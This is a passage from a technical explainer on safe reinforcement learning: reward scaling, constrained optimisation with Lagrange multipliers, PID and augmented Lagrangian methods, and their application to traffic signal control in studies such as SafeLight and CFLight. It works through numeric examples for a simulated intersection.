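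The penalties almost certainly stay far from −100 in normal operation. Average queues ranged from 11 vehicles with the full reward to 30 with both penalties removed, so the queue term would average at most 9 points, even before the division. With the intersection's 12 approach lanes, waiting would have to total 40,000 vehicle-seconds to reach −100 on its own, for example 200 vehicles that have each waited 200 seconds. A poor policy early in training might cause that, but Alsaqabi does not report waiting totals or how often clipping occurred. The reward cannot reach the upper limit, because that would take more than 333 vehicles in a single green period of at most a minute.

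None of these penalties concerns safety. If a designer added a 1,000-point crash penalty to this reward and kept the clipping, the penalty would shrink to roughly a tenth of its intended size.

A lower limit at zero has a similar effect. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a legged robot to cross obstacles, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and then raises any negative total to 0. Rewards can't be negative in this method because its constraints work by cutting off future reward. But every step that scores below −0.5 before the bonus gets the same reward of 0, so a designer can't rely on a large penalty inside such a reward.

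### Separate critics

Using separate critics for performance and safety keeps rare penalties from disturbing the performance estimates. *BeamDojo* (2025) does this for a humanoid robot that must walk on narrow footholds. One critic learns only from the rewards for a regular gait, which arrive at every step, and the other learns only from the sparse reward for good foot placement.

The clearest test comes from *TactileStep* (2026), in which a humanoid robot learns to place its feet gently and securely. The paper's ablation compares one critic with two, using the same reward terms and amount of training.

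| Terrain | Landing force, one critic | Landing force, two critics |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 307 N | 278 N |
| Slope | 336 N | 297 N |
| Stairs down | 580 N | 321 N |
| Stairs up | 403 N | 304 N |
| Platform down | 334 N | 311 N |
| Platform up | 421 N | 311 N |

On every terrain, the landing force is 7% to 45% lower with two critics. This is good evidence for separating the critics, although landing force is a milder problem than a violation that occurs in 1% of steps. The safety critic still has to learn from few examples, and the extra networks need more computation if every limit gets its own critic.

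### Scaling before adding

*Decomposer* (2026) points out that when a program adds the rewards and then normalises the sum, the component with the largest variance can dominate the advantage. Summing also discards information, because any two outcomes with the same weighted sum get the same advantage, as *BalCapRL* (2026) proves. This happens to plans A and C when the penalty is one second per conflict.

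As a remedy, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose in *GDPO* to normalise each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. For example, when two attempts are scored on two pass-or-fail tests and one attempt fails both, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or two. Normalising the rewards separately gives it 0.71 for passing one test and 1.41 for passing both.

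The method scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format over five training runs in which a language model learned to call software tools. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, it matched the method's gain in correctness but failed to converge on format. In *LightningRL* (2026), which trains for accuracy and speed together, removing separate normalisation made training noisier and slower and lowered the best performance.

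These results are about learning speed and final scores, and they don't show that a safety limit holds. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly. This is true of the intersection, where normalising delay and conflicts across the three plans is equivalent to a penalty of about 1.03 seconds per conflict, so plan A ranks first and plan B still ranks last.

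The method has a worse flaw when a safety penalty is rare. A single violation in a group of eight gets a safety advantage of about −2.6 regardless of the size of the penalty the designer chose, so how strongly training discourages violations depends on the weight applied afterwards and on how often groups contain a violation. A designer who wants to control this should instead divide each reward by a fixed constant and adjust the weights to match.

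Scaling the critic's targets avoids distorting the reward because it applies one scale to all of it. *Pop-Art*, a method from van Hasselt and colleagues, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the targets. Whenever these change, it adjusts the critic's last layer so that existing predictions stay the same. Across 57 Atari games, the typical size of the updates varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the games, so removing the distortion from clipping did little harm to overall performance.

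How rewards are scaled matters when penalties are extreme. In *Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control* (2022), a simulated arm had to reach the bottom of a hole and received a large penalty for hitting the ground. When rewards were scaled using the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the arm stopped near the entrance. With robust scaling, which is less sensitive to extreme values, it reached down the hole. At least one traffic-signal method, *C²T* (2026), normalises its reward streams separately and also uses soft clipping and a mask for risky situations.

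### Warm starts and gradual limits

Scaling does not help if no attempt ever satisfies the constraints that gate the reward. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* notes that choosing tasks more cleverly cannot create a signal where the chance of success is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that making success reachable is enough to give some groups a signal. A designer can make success reachable by starting from a controller that already works tolerably, such as fixed signal timing, or from easier conditions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends recording, from the first step, the share of groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, because the other training figures can look healthy after learning has stopped.

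An existing safe controller can also take over during training. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated walking robots inside a safe region that widens over time. Whenever a robot leaves the region, a recovery controller steers it back to a standing position. If the robot's movements and the recovery controller are both deterministic, the program can calculate the exact value of the states where recovery begins and use it as the critic's target at the edge of the region. The update ignores the steps on which the recovery controller acted, because the learner did not choose those actions.

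Over ten seeds, this method reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three robots compared with a standard algorithm, with equal or better final reward. On the robot where recovery failed most often, all ten runs succeeded, but only two did when the update also counted the recovery controller's actions as the learner's own. The comparison assumes a good recovery controller, which someone has to build or train first.

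Gradual limits can tighten or loosen during training. *CaT* starts with weak enforcement, raising the maximum termination probability of its soft constraints from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues do the same for the lunar robot over the first 60% of training, to keep it from settling too early into overly cautious behaviour. SafeExplorer instead starts with tight restrictions and relaxes them. So do Canales and colleagues with the excavator, whose commands start at half strength and increase by a tenth of full strength per episode. The difference makes sense, since a mistake with an 11.5-ton machine might do serious damage, while a simulated fall does none.

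The evidence that the schedules themselves help is weak. The failed versions in *CaT* lacked both graded terminations and a schedule, and neither the lunar study nor the excavator study compares its schedule with a fixed setting. For the intersection, a designer training in simulation could start with the gate at 10 conflicts an hour and lower it to 6. Plan C earns the most with the gate at 10, so the final stage has to last long enough for the controller to stop using it.

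## Constrained optimisation: letting training set the price of safety

Penalties and gates require the designer to guess a number, such as a weight or a midpoint. In constrained optimisation, the designer supplies only the limit. The training program raises the weight on safety while the controller exceeds the limit and lowers the weight while the controller is below the limit.

### The problem and the training loop

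A *constrained Markov decision process* is a reinforcement-learning problem with a safety cost beside the reward and a limit on the expected total of that cost. Eitan Altman set out the theory in his book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), the standard reference in later work. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total safety cost and $d$ the limit, the problem is

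$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Most methods move the limit into the objective, which gives the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the multiplier, a price per unit of safety cost that is never negative. At a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises the Lagrangian also maximises the ordinary reward $r - \lambda c$. This is the weighted sum again, except that training now changes the weight. The loop has four steps:

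1. Run the current policy and record the performance reward $r$ and the safety cost $c$ at every step.
2. Estimate the future reward and cost that each action leads to.
3. Update the policy as in ordinary reinforcement learning, with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.
4. Update the multiplier and return to the first step.

For the last step, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, use the common rule

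$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(C - d)\big)$$

where $C$ is the measured cost of the latest run and $\alpha$ is a step size.

### The loop on the three plans

Suppose each round lasts one hour and the controller runs the plan with the highest score at the current multiplier. The limit is 5 conflicts an hour, the step size is 0.05 and the multiplier starts at 0.12. An hour of plan C exceeds the limit by 5 conflicts, which raises the multiplier by 0.25. An hour of plan A stays 3 conflicts below the limit, which lowers the multiplier by 0.15. As with a fixed weight, the controller runs plan C while the multiplier is below 1 and plan A while it is above 1.

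The first four hours all go to plan C, which lifts the multiplier to 1.12. After that, the same eight hours repeat forever:

| Hour of the cycle | Multiplier | Plan | Conflicts | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | A | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.97 | C | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 1.22 | A | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.07 | A | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.92 | C | 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.17 | A | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 1.02 | A | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.87 | C | 10 | 12 |
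| Average | 1.05 | | 5 | 7 |

The average is exactly 5 conflicts an hour and 7 seconds saved per vehicle. Plan B has the same number of conflicts but saves 6 seconds, and the loop never runs it.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the multiplier as a memory of how far the controller has fallen short. Here it rises by 0.05 for each conflict over the limit, so its rise from 0.12 to 1.12 reflects the 20 excess conflicts in the first four hours. The cycle never offsets those conflicts, so the average is still 5.2 after 100 hours and approaches 5 only because the early excess is spread over more hours.

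### Why the average comes out right

For any multiplier, the highest value of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the performance of every policy that meets the limit. With the three plans, the bound is the largest of $4 + 3\lambda$, $6$ and $12 - 5\lambda$. It is 9.5 seconds at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 8.5 at $\lambda = 1.5$, and its lowest value is 7, at $\lambda = 1$. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest bound and the best achievable performance. The loop achieves 7 seconds, so the gap here is zero. If the controller had to pick one plan and keep it, it could achieve at most plan B's 6 seconds, and the gap would be 1.

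Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning whenever rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the limit, as plan A does.

Their proof describes each policy by the share of (discounted) time it spends in each combination of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these shares. Any two policies can be mixed in any proportion, because there is always a third policy whose shares are the weighted average of theirs. The best achievable performance is therefore a concave function of the limit, which closes the gap. At the intersection, the best performance for a limit $d$ between 2 and 10 is $d + 2$ seconds, a straight line. Without mixing, it would rise in steps at 5 and 10.

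Neural networks can represent most policies only approximately. Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap stays small if the approximation is good enough, but their bound is loose over long horizons. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01 in the action probabilities, the bound allows an error of up to 1 in the time shares, out of a possible 2.

The result can also fail when the designer is unsure how the environment behaves and trains against the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range, and the duality gap is zero only if that range is a single value. A designer who trains a signal controller against several possible traffic models therefore can't rely on the theorem.

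### Stopping the loop

A zero duality gap guarantees that a correct Lagrange multiplier exists, but optimising with that multiplier may not produce the right policy. At the intersection, the correct multiplier is 1, at which plan A, plan C and every mixture of the two score equally. If the designer stops the loop and installs the current policy, the intersection will run either plan A or plan C permanently, rather than the average that the loop achieved.

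Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise stay in the corridor between them. A policy that meets these requirements scores highest only when the reward weights for both regions are exactly 1, and at those weights every other policy scores just as high. They expect such ties to be widespread because a weighted reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness, whereas a constrained problem often requires some.

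They do prove that if the loop never stops, the controller's long-run behaviour meets the limit with probability one and its average performance is within $\alpha B^2/2$ of the best possible. Here $B$ is the largest amount by which a single step can exceed or fall below the limit. For the three plans, this gap is at most $0.05 \times 25/2 = 0.625$ seconds.

Their remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after the controller is installed, using the costs it measures. During training, the controller receives the multiplier as an input and learns a good policy for every value of it. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to watch four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, and all 100 test runs met all four requirements. A signal controller of this kind would need sensors that count near misses for as long as it operates.

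Another option is to save the policies from every round and draw one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that any single draw may break the limit badly. If the designer draws once, at installation, the junction has a 3 in 8 chance of running plan C permanently. Lu, Lin and colleagues say that in practice people install the final policy and give up the guarantee. A method has *last-iterate convergence* if the final policy comes close to the best performance and to meeting the limit.

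### Slower prices, smaller steps and damping

Real training has a second source of oscillation, because a neural network takes time to respond to a change in the multiplier. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a standard method on the two-region problem, the multiplier passed the switching value after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000. The multiplier kept climbing in between, so the violations grew larger than they would have if the policy had switched immediately.

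Girstl and colleagues attribute the delay to critics that learn to predict $r - \lambda c$, because a large change in $\lambda$ makes all their predictions outdated. Their method predicts reward and cost separately, from a shared forecast of future situations, and applies $\lambda$ only when it chooses an action.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) deals with the delay by learning at three speeds. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so the policy has time to adapt to each value of the multiplier. But a slow multiplier also leaves the controller unsafe for longer. With a step size of 0.005 instead of 0.05, the intersection would run plan C for its first 36 hours rather than its first four.

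*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) enforces the limit inside every policy update. Each update looks for the policy with the highest estimated performance that satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,E\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d$$

The first term is the cost of the current policy $\pi_k$. The second estimates how much the new policy would change that cost, using the *cost advantage* $A_C$, which is an action's extra future cost compared with the current policy's average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that these estimates use data from the current policy only. They are reliable only for policies close to it, so the method also keeps the new policy's action probabilities within a *trust region* of radius $\delta$ around the current ones.

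The method's bound on the worst violation after an update is weak. It allows an excess of $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest expected cost advantage in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that factor is about 1,400.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that simple multiplier methods had done as well or better in an earlier comparison. They keep the multiplier and treat its oscillation as a control engineering problem. The usual update adds up past violations of the cost limit, which engineers call *integral control*. The sum keeps growing until the cost is back at the limit, so the multiplier peaks when it should already have come down.

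They analyse the simpler problem of minimising a loss $f(x)$ while holding $g(x)$ at zero. If the policy parameters $x$ and the multiplier change continuously, then

$$\dot x = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha g$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot x + A\dot x + \alpha\, g\, \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

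This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with the curvature $A$ as friction. If the multiplier also responds to the current size of the excess (*proportional control*), the friction becomes $A + \beta \nabla g \nabla g^{\top}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the response and the added term is never negative. A third, *derivative* term responds to the trend in the cost and so acts earlier, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it can cause instability. The three terms make up *PID control*.

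At the intersection, let $x$ be the probability of running plan C in a given hour. Delay and conflicts are both linear in $x$, so $A$ is zero. A controller that learned $x$ gradually with the usual update would oscillate around the correct value of 3/8 indefinitely. Adding the proportional term would make it settle there. In a simulation of a four-legged robot pressing buttons, with a cost limit of 200, the ordinary multiplier made the cost oscillate throughout training. PID control damped the oscillations and kept the cost within the limit.

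### Augmented Lagrangians

An *augmented Lagrangian* replaces the constant price per unit of cost with a squared penalty, so the price of each further unit rises as the cost does. Written for a safety cost, the version that Lu and colleagues use maximises

$$J(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\max\!\left(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)^2$$

where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty. After each round, the multiplier rises by $\beta/2$ times the excess.

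If the controller can learn any random mixture of the three plans, with $\beta = 0.5$ and the multiplier again starting at 0.12, the best mixture averages 6.76 conflicts in the first round, then 5.88, 5.44 and 5.22. The distance from the limit halves each time. Each multiplier now has a single best average, so the controller no longer jumps between 2 and 10 conflicts. A controller that could not randomise would choose plan B from the first round, with a score of 5.99 against 5.14 for C and 4 for A, whereas no constant penalty per conflict would make it choose B.

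Lu and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for problems with a limited number of states and for a simple class of policies, but not for neural networks. The number of gradient calculations their guarantee requires grows with the sixth power of the accuracy, so halving the error can take 64 times as many. On standard robot tasks with neural networks, they report results comparable to those of well-tuned multiplier methods and Constrained Policy Optimization. The advantage of their method is therefore that designers have more reason to trust the final policy.

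In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to policies that generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The Lagrangian steers each denoising step, so a fluctuating multiplier disturbs the choice of action as well as the training. The squared term smooths the steering near the limit. They also say that this term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which seems too strong, because when the multiplier is positive, the objectives with and without the term agree only on actions whose predicted cost equals the limit.

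### Penalties that act before the limit

A multiplier that starts low rises only after the controller has exceeded the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, add a penalty that begins inside it. If $g$ is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) \qquad \text{for } g \le -\frac{1}{\tau^2}$$

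and it continues as a straight line of slope $\tau$ beyond that point, so that it never becomes infinite. The slope acts as the multiplier. With $\tau = 10$, a controller 3 conflicts below the limit pays 0.03 seconds for one more conflict an hour, while a controller 0.1 below it pays 1 second. One second is the exchange rate between plans A and C, so the best mixture stops at 4.9 conflicts and saves 6.9 seconds. The loss of 0.1 seconds equals $1/\tau$, which is the most that their theorem allows for one constraint, leaving aside a bonus for exploration that they also add.

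They tested the method on four simulated robots with speed limits, over six random seeds. Each cell gives the average return, then the average cost.

| Robot | Cost limit | Ordinary multiplier | Earlier log penalty | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,307 / 259 | 1,096 / 247 | 1,342 / 239 |
| Walker | 333 | 2,785 / 295 | 3,138 / 344 | 3,572 / 313 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,966 / 505 | 3,752 / 449 |
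| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,303 / 515 | 3,835 / 476 | 3,747 / 432 |

Their method is the only one of the three that stays within the limit on every robot. Its cost is also far steadier, with a 95% interval of ±16 on HalfCheetah, compared with ±294 for the ordinary multiplier. Acting early can't be the whole explanation, since the older method also has a logarithmic penalty and broke the limit on three of the four robots.

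Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reward the controller for keeping its cost below the limit. The reward levels off at a maximum set by $\alpha$ (here a shape setting, not a step size) and turns smoothly into a penalty as the cost passes the limit. A fixed factor $\eta$ multiplies the whole term, so the method has no multiplier to update. They state that the result solves the original constrained problem if $\eta$ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier.

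This is not quite right, because the reward for staying below the limit also pulls the controller further inside it. At the intersection, where the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ is 1, setting $\eta = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$ leads to 4.3 conflicts an hour and 6.3 seconds saved. The margin below the limit is $\alpha \ln(\eta/\lambda^*)$, so it almost disappears with $\alpha = 0.1$. This fits the paper's experiments on two simulated robots, where $\alpha = 0.1$ earned more reward but often broke the limit, while $\alpha = 0.5$ kept to it. The margin is useful protection against noisy estimates, but it reduces performance somewhat.

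### Trading between hours

Even with all these refinements, a limit on the average still lets quiet hours offset dangerous ones. The basic loop runs plan C in three hours out of eight, and an augmented Lagrangian that learns the best mixture of plans runs it just as often, but in random order.

If the designer wants to limit conflicts in each hour, the safety cost has to be defined hour by hour, for example as the number of conflicts above 5, with a limit of zero. If every hour matches its plan's average, the same loop runs plan C for five hours, raises the multiplier to 1.37 and then switches permanently to plan B.

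However, no policy can be strictly below a limit of zero, so the condition for a zero duality gap fails, and the multiplier can rise but never fall. In plan B's ten typical hours, the hours with 6 and 15 conflicts would add 0.55 to the multiplier, which would keep rising until the controller moved to plan A. A small positive limit allows the multiplier to fall again.

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, check the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. They divide the total cost of each episode by the limit and cap the result at 1, so every violation counts as 1. The designer specifies a safe reference distribution: what share of episodes should have no cost, what share may break the limit and how the rest should spread out. The program then calculates

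$$U = \text{risk under the reference} + \lambda \times \text{mismatch with the reference}$$

The measure of mismatch, a *Stein discrepancy*, requires only a sample of recent episode costs and the formula for the reference. If $U$ is below a threshold, the next update pursues reward. If it is above, the next update only reduces cost and ignores reward, so better performance cannot offset a violation during this recovery mode. Here $\lambda$ sets how strict the check is and does not weigh cost against reward.

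Chemingui and colleagues built SteinGate on top of Constrained Policy Optimization and compared it with Constrained Policy Optimization alone and with *EVO*, which fits a statistical model to the most extreme costs. They used simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 and ran six seeds. The table shows the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, then the average return in those episodes.

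| Task | Constrained Policy Optimization | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 26% / 19.2 | 99% / 3.7 | 99% / 9.8 |
| Car, reach goals | 26% / 22.9 | 100% / 3.2 | 100% / 12.7 |
| Point robot, circle | 78% / 47.2 | 99% / 44.3 | 99% / 46.2 |
| Car, circle | 58% / 18.2 | 100% / 15.6 | 100% / 16.8 |

SteinGate keeps to the limit about as reliably as EVO and achieves three to four times the return on the goal tasks. Its return there is about half that of Constrained Policy Optimization. Some of the difference in safety comes from the requirement itself, since a limit on the average allows individual episodes to exceed it.

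Because of the cap, SteinGate does not account for the size of a violation, and neither does a limit on the probability of violation. If the program stays in recovery mode, the controller may be unsafe or the reference may be too strict for the task, and $U$ alone is not enough to tell which.

### Is a limit only a hidden price?

A sceptic can object that a limit on conflicts still implies a trade-off between safety and performance. Paternain and colleagues show that varying the limit produces the same set of efficient compromises as varying the weights in a weighted sum. On this view, a designer who chooses a limit of 5 conflicts rather than 6 implicitly decides how many seconds a near miss is worth, even without stating a figure.

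The first half of the objection is correct. The multiplier sets how much delay the controller accepts to avoid one conflict, which at the intersection comes to 1 second. Designers should look at it, because it shows how much the limit reduces performance. It can also reveal that a limit is impossible to meet. If the designer allowed only 1 conflict an hour, the multiplier would eventually rise by 0.05 an hour forever.

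But the same price can lead to different outcomes. At the intersection, the price is 1 second for every limit between 2 and 10 conflicts, so a designer who knew only the price could not tell whether to expect an average of 3 conflicts or 9.

The penalty weight needed to meet the same limit also depends on conditions. Suppose heavier traffic raises the delay saved by plan C from 12 to 20 seconds but leaves the conflicts unchanged. A fixed weight of 1.5, which led to plan A before, now leads to plan C and twice the acceptable number of conflicts. A multiplier would rise to about 2 and keep the average at 5 conflicts. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* reports a similar effect in simulated robots: those that can earn more reward need a larger penalty to stay within the same kind of limit. The right weight can shift even within one training run, because reward is low at first and rises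 as the controller learns.

A fixed weight is enough when conditions are steady and only one policy is best at the right weight. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the ordinary loop then approaches that policy. If plan B saved 8 seconds instead of 6, any weight between 0.8 and 1.33 would select it, and the loop would stop at 0.87 after three hours of plan C. The designer could then train with 0.87 as an ordinary penalty weight until the traffic changes.

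A penalty applied only to conflicts above the limit can still work when traffic gets heavier. If it applies to the average number of conflicts, a weight of 3 seconds per excess conflict would keep the intersection within its limit in both present and heavier traffic, because the multiplier would not rise above about 2 in either.

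## Traffic signals: the rules, the methods and the results

Researchers have tested masks, penalties and multipliers on simulated traffic signals, sometimes at the same few intersections. Their results show how much less safe a learned signal controller is without any constraint, and how much delay each method adds.

### How a signal works

A signal gives green to one *phase* at a time. A phase is a set of traffic movements that can share the junction because their paths do not cross or because one can yield to another. Where people drive on the right, the movement that yields is usually a left turn. A *protected* left turn has green while oncoming traffic waits. A *permitted* left turn shares its green with oncoming traffic, so the driver has to find a gap. Permitted turns reduce delay but carry a higher risk of collision.

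The *minimum green* keeps a phase on long enough for drivers to respond or pedestrians to cross. The *maximum green* limits how long one road can stay green while others wait. A *clearance interval* separates conflicting phases. During this interval, the light turns yellow, and then every approach shows red briefly so that vehicles already in the junction can leave.

Pedestrians need more time than vehicles to clear a crossing. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (Poudel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard timing plan for crossings on a campus road in Charlotte, North Carolina. Vehicles get 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of all-red. Pedestrians get at least 7 seconds to start crossing and 9 more to finish, because walking 32 feet at 3.5 feet per second takes about 9 seconds.

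*Fixed timing* repeats the same plan regardless of traffic. *Actuated control* uses detectors to extend or end each green light within a minimum and maximum duration. A controller trained by reinforcement learning typically picks the next phase every five or ten seconds.

### What average delay leaves out

Most designers reward a signal controller for reducing vehicle delay, waiting or queues. A controller can improve these averages by delaying people who have little weight in them, such as drivers on a quiet side street. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) simulates a junction with 600 vehicles an hour in each east-west lane and 200 in each north-south lane. With those flows, saving each east-west driver one second improves the average as long as each north-south driver is delayed by less than three seconds.

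They also show how far a controller will shift traffic when its reward favours one direction. In this test, demand was equal in both directions, and the reward came from a language model that compared traffic situations according to a written instruction. The controller let through almost equal numbers when the instruction was to balance the directions. The north-south share rose to 58% when the instruction gave that direction priority for buses, and to 77% when it required high throughput there for emergency vehicles.

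Vehicle delay does not include the time pedestrians spend waiting, so a controller rewarded for reducing it can make them wait without lowering its reward. The controller can also save time by using permitted left turns and switching phases often, both of which can cause near misses.

### Rules to build in and quantities to limit

Some rules should never be broken, and others concern quantities that a designer can only keep low.

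| Rule or quantity | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Green for two crossing streams | Left out of the available phases |
| Yellow, all-red and pedestrian clearance | Fixed intervals that the controller cannot shorten |
| Minimum and maximum green | Action mask |
| Near misses and hard braking | Limit |
| Long waits for side streets and pedestrians | Limit, with a mask as a backstop |
| Emissions | Limit |

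The program can check the first three rows exactly, because they depend only on which lights are on and for how long. Near misses also depend on drivers, so no rule about the lights can exclude them.

A limit called a "safety constraint" may not concern safety. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines three such constraints for a network of intersections: an average queue of at most 50 vehicles, an expected longest wait of at most 120 seconds and a minimum throughput. None of them limits the number of conflicts. The waiting limit applies to an average, so a network whose longest wait alternates between 40 and 200 seconds would meet it.

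### Action masking at a junction in Lemgo

Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, built a mask that blocks forbidden phase changes at a simulated junction in Lemgo, Germany. The controller chooses among eight phases, including one that is all-red. A graph records which phase may follow which, and how long each must or may last. For example, vehicles from the north and south can get a green light only after east-west traffic has had time to clear during all-red. Before each choice, the program checks the current phase and how long it has lasted, then sets the probability of every forbidden phase to zero.

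They compared the mask with a *safety layer*, which lets the controller propose any action and overrides illegal ones. They trained each version five times. Two runs with the safety layer got stuck at a poor policy, while all five with the mask reached a good one, most of them in about half the training time. A third version added comfort rules to the mask, such as a ban on returning to the same green straight after all-red, since doing so annoys drivers who have just stopped.

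The table shows the longest waits in seconds, averaged over lanes or crosswalks and over the three best runs of each version.

| Controller | Vehicle wait | Pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | 62.2 | 14.1 |
| Mask for safety rules | 53.3 | 18.7 |
| Mask with comfort rules added | 58.4 | 14.8 |

With the safety mask, vehicles waited 9 seconds less and pedestrians almost 5 seconds more. The reward favored this tradeoff because it penalized a second of waiting at a crosswalk only a quarter as much as a second in a vehicle lane. The five runs with that mask show the same tradeoff. In the three with the shortest vehicle waits, vehicles waited 51 to 52 seconds and pedestrians 19 to 22. In the other two, vehicles waited 57 and 59 seconds and pedestrians about 15.

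All these controllers obeyed every rule in the graph. A mask therefore makes the signals follow the rules but doesn't stop the controller from trading one group's time for another's. Müller and Sabatelli describe the result as safe at all times, which is true of the signal changes they encoded, but they did not measure near misses.

### SafeLight: the same safety rules in three places

In *SafeLight*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) asked where in the learning program a safety rule works best. Their rules come from a US government manual on signal timing and mostly concern left turns. Under one rule, a permitted left turn counts as unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic is above 45 miles per hour.

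The *action* version filters the controller's choices, changing the signal to red when a permitted left turn is unsafe. The *loss* version adds a term to the training objective that measures how far the controller's preferences are from those the rules recommend. The *reward* version uses the same distance as a penalty in the reward. The loss and reward versions do not override the controller's choices after training.

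Du and colleagues provoked collisions by making simulated drivers more likely to ignore vehicles already in the junction. The collision counts can be used to rank controllers under this stress test, but not to predict real crash rates. The table gives averages over ten runs at an artificial intersection.

| Controller | Average delay (seconds) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on delay alone | 10.7 | 24.5 |
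| Fixed timing | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| Weighted sum of delay and safety rewards | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| SafeLight, action version | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight, loss version | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| SafeLight, reward version | 16.6 | 0.0 |

The controller trained on delay alone had the shortest delay but three and a half times as many collisions as fixed timing. This is direct evidence of trading safety for performance, at least under aggressive driving. The reward version removed the collisions and increased delay by 56%, but its delay was still 39% below fixed timing's.

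An ordinary weighted sum did fairly well here. With a different learning algorithm, it also worked when the phases followed a fixed cycle, but it did not keep collisions low when the controller could choose any phase next. Du and colleagues say it failed because the weights need tuning for each setting.

In principle, the action version should have prevented every collision. Du and colleagues replayed the collisions that still occurred and found all of them involved a yellow light. In one case, a car turned left at the end of its green while an oncoming car drove through on yellow. In another, a car entered on yellow and was still in the junction when the light turned red. Rules about left turns do not cover these cases, which depend on the length of the clearance interval.

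### CFLight: learning from collisions that could have been avoided

After each simulated collision, *CFLight* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewinds to the moment before it and uses a learned model to predict what would have happened under each of the other signal phases. It adds these predictions to the controller's training data. If the chosen phase led to two collisions and an alternative would have led to none, with the same waiting time, the alternative gets a reward of 2.

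The researchers built three versions. One uses the safety information in the reward, one in the training objective (the loss), and one in the estimated value of each phase. They tested on an artificial intersection and on a model of a real one in Cologne, again with drivers set to cause many collisions. Each cell gives average delay in seconds, then collisions.

| Controller | Artificial | Cologne |
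|---|---|---|
| Trained on delay alone | 4.2 / 19.0 | 5.5 / 40.1 |
| Fixed timing | 31.2 / 7.6 | 67.3 / 35.1 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 22.2 / 13.2 | 44.1 / 41.3 |
| SafeLight, action version | 4.7 / 15.9 | 23.3 / 13.2 |
| Weighted sum | 9.3 / 3.5 | 12.6 / 20.3 |
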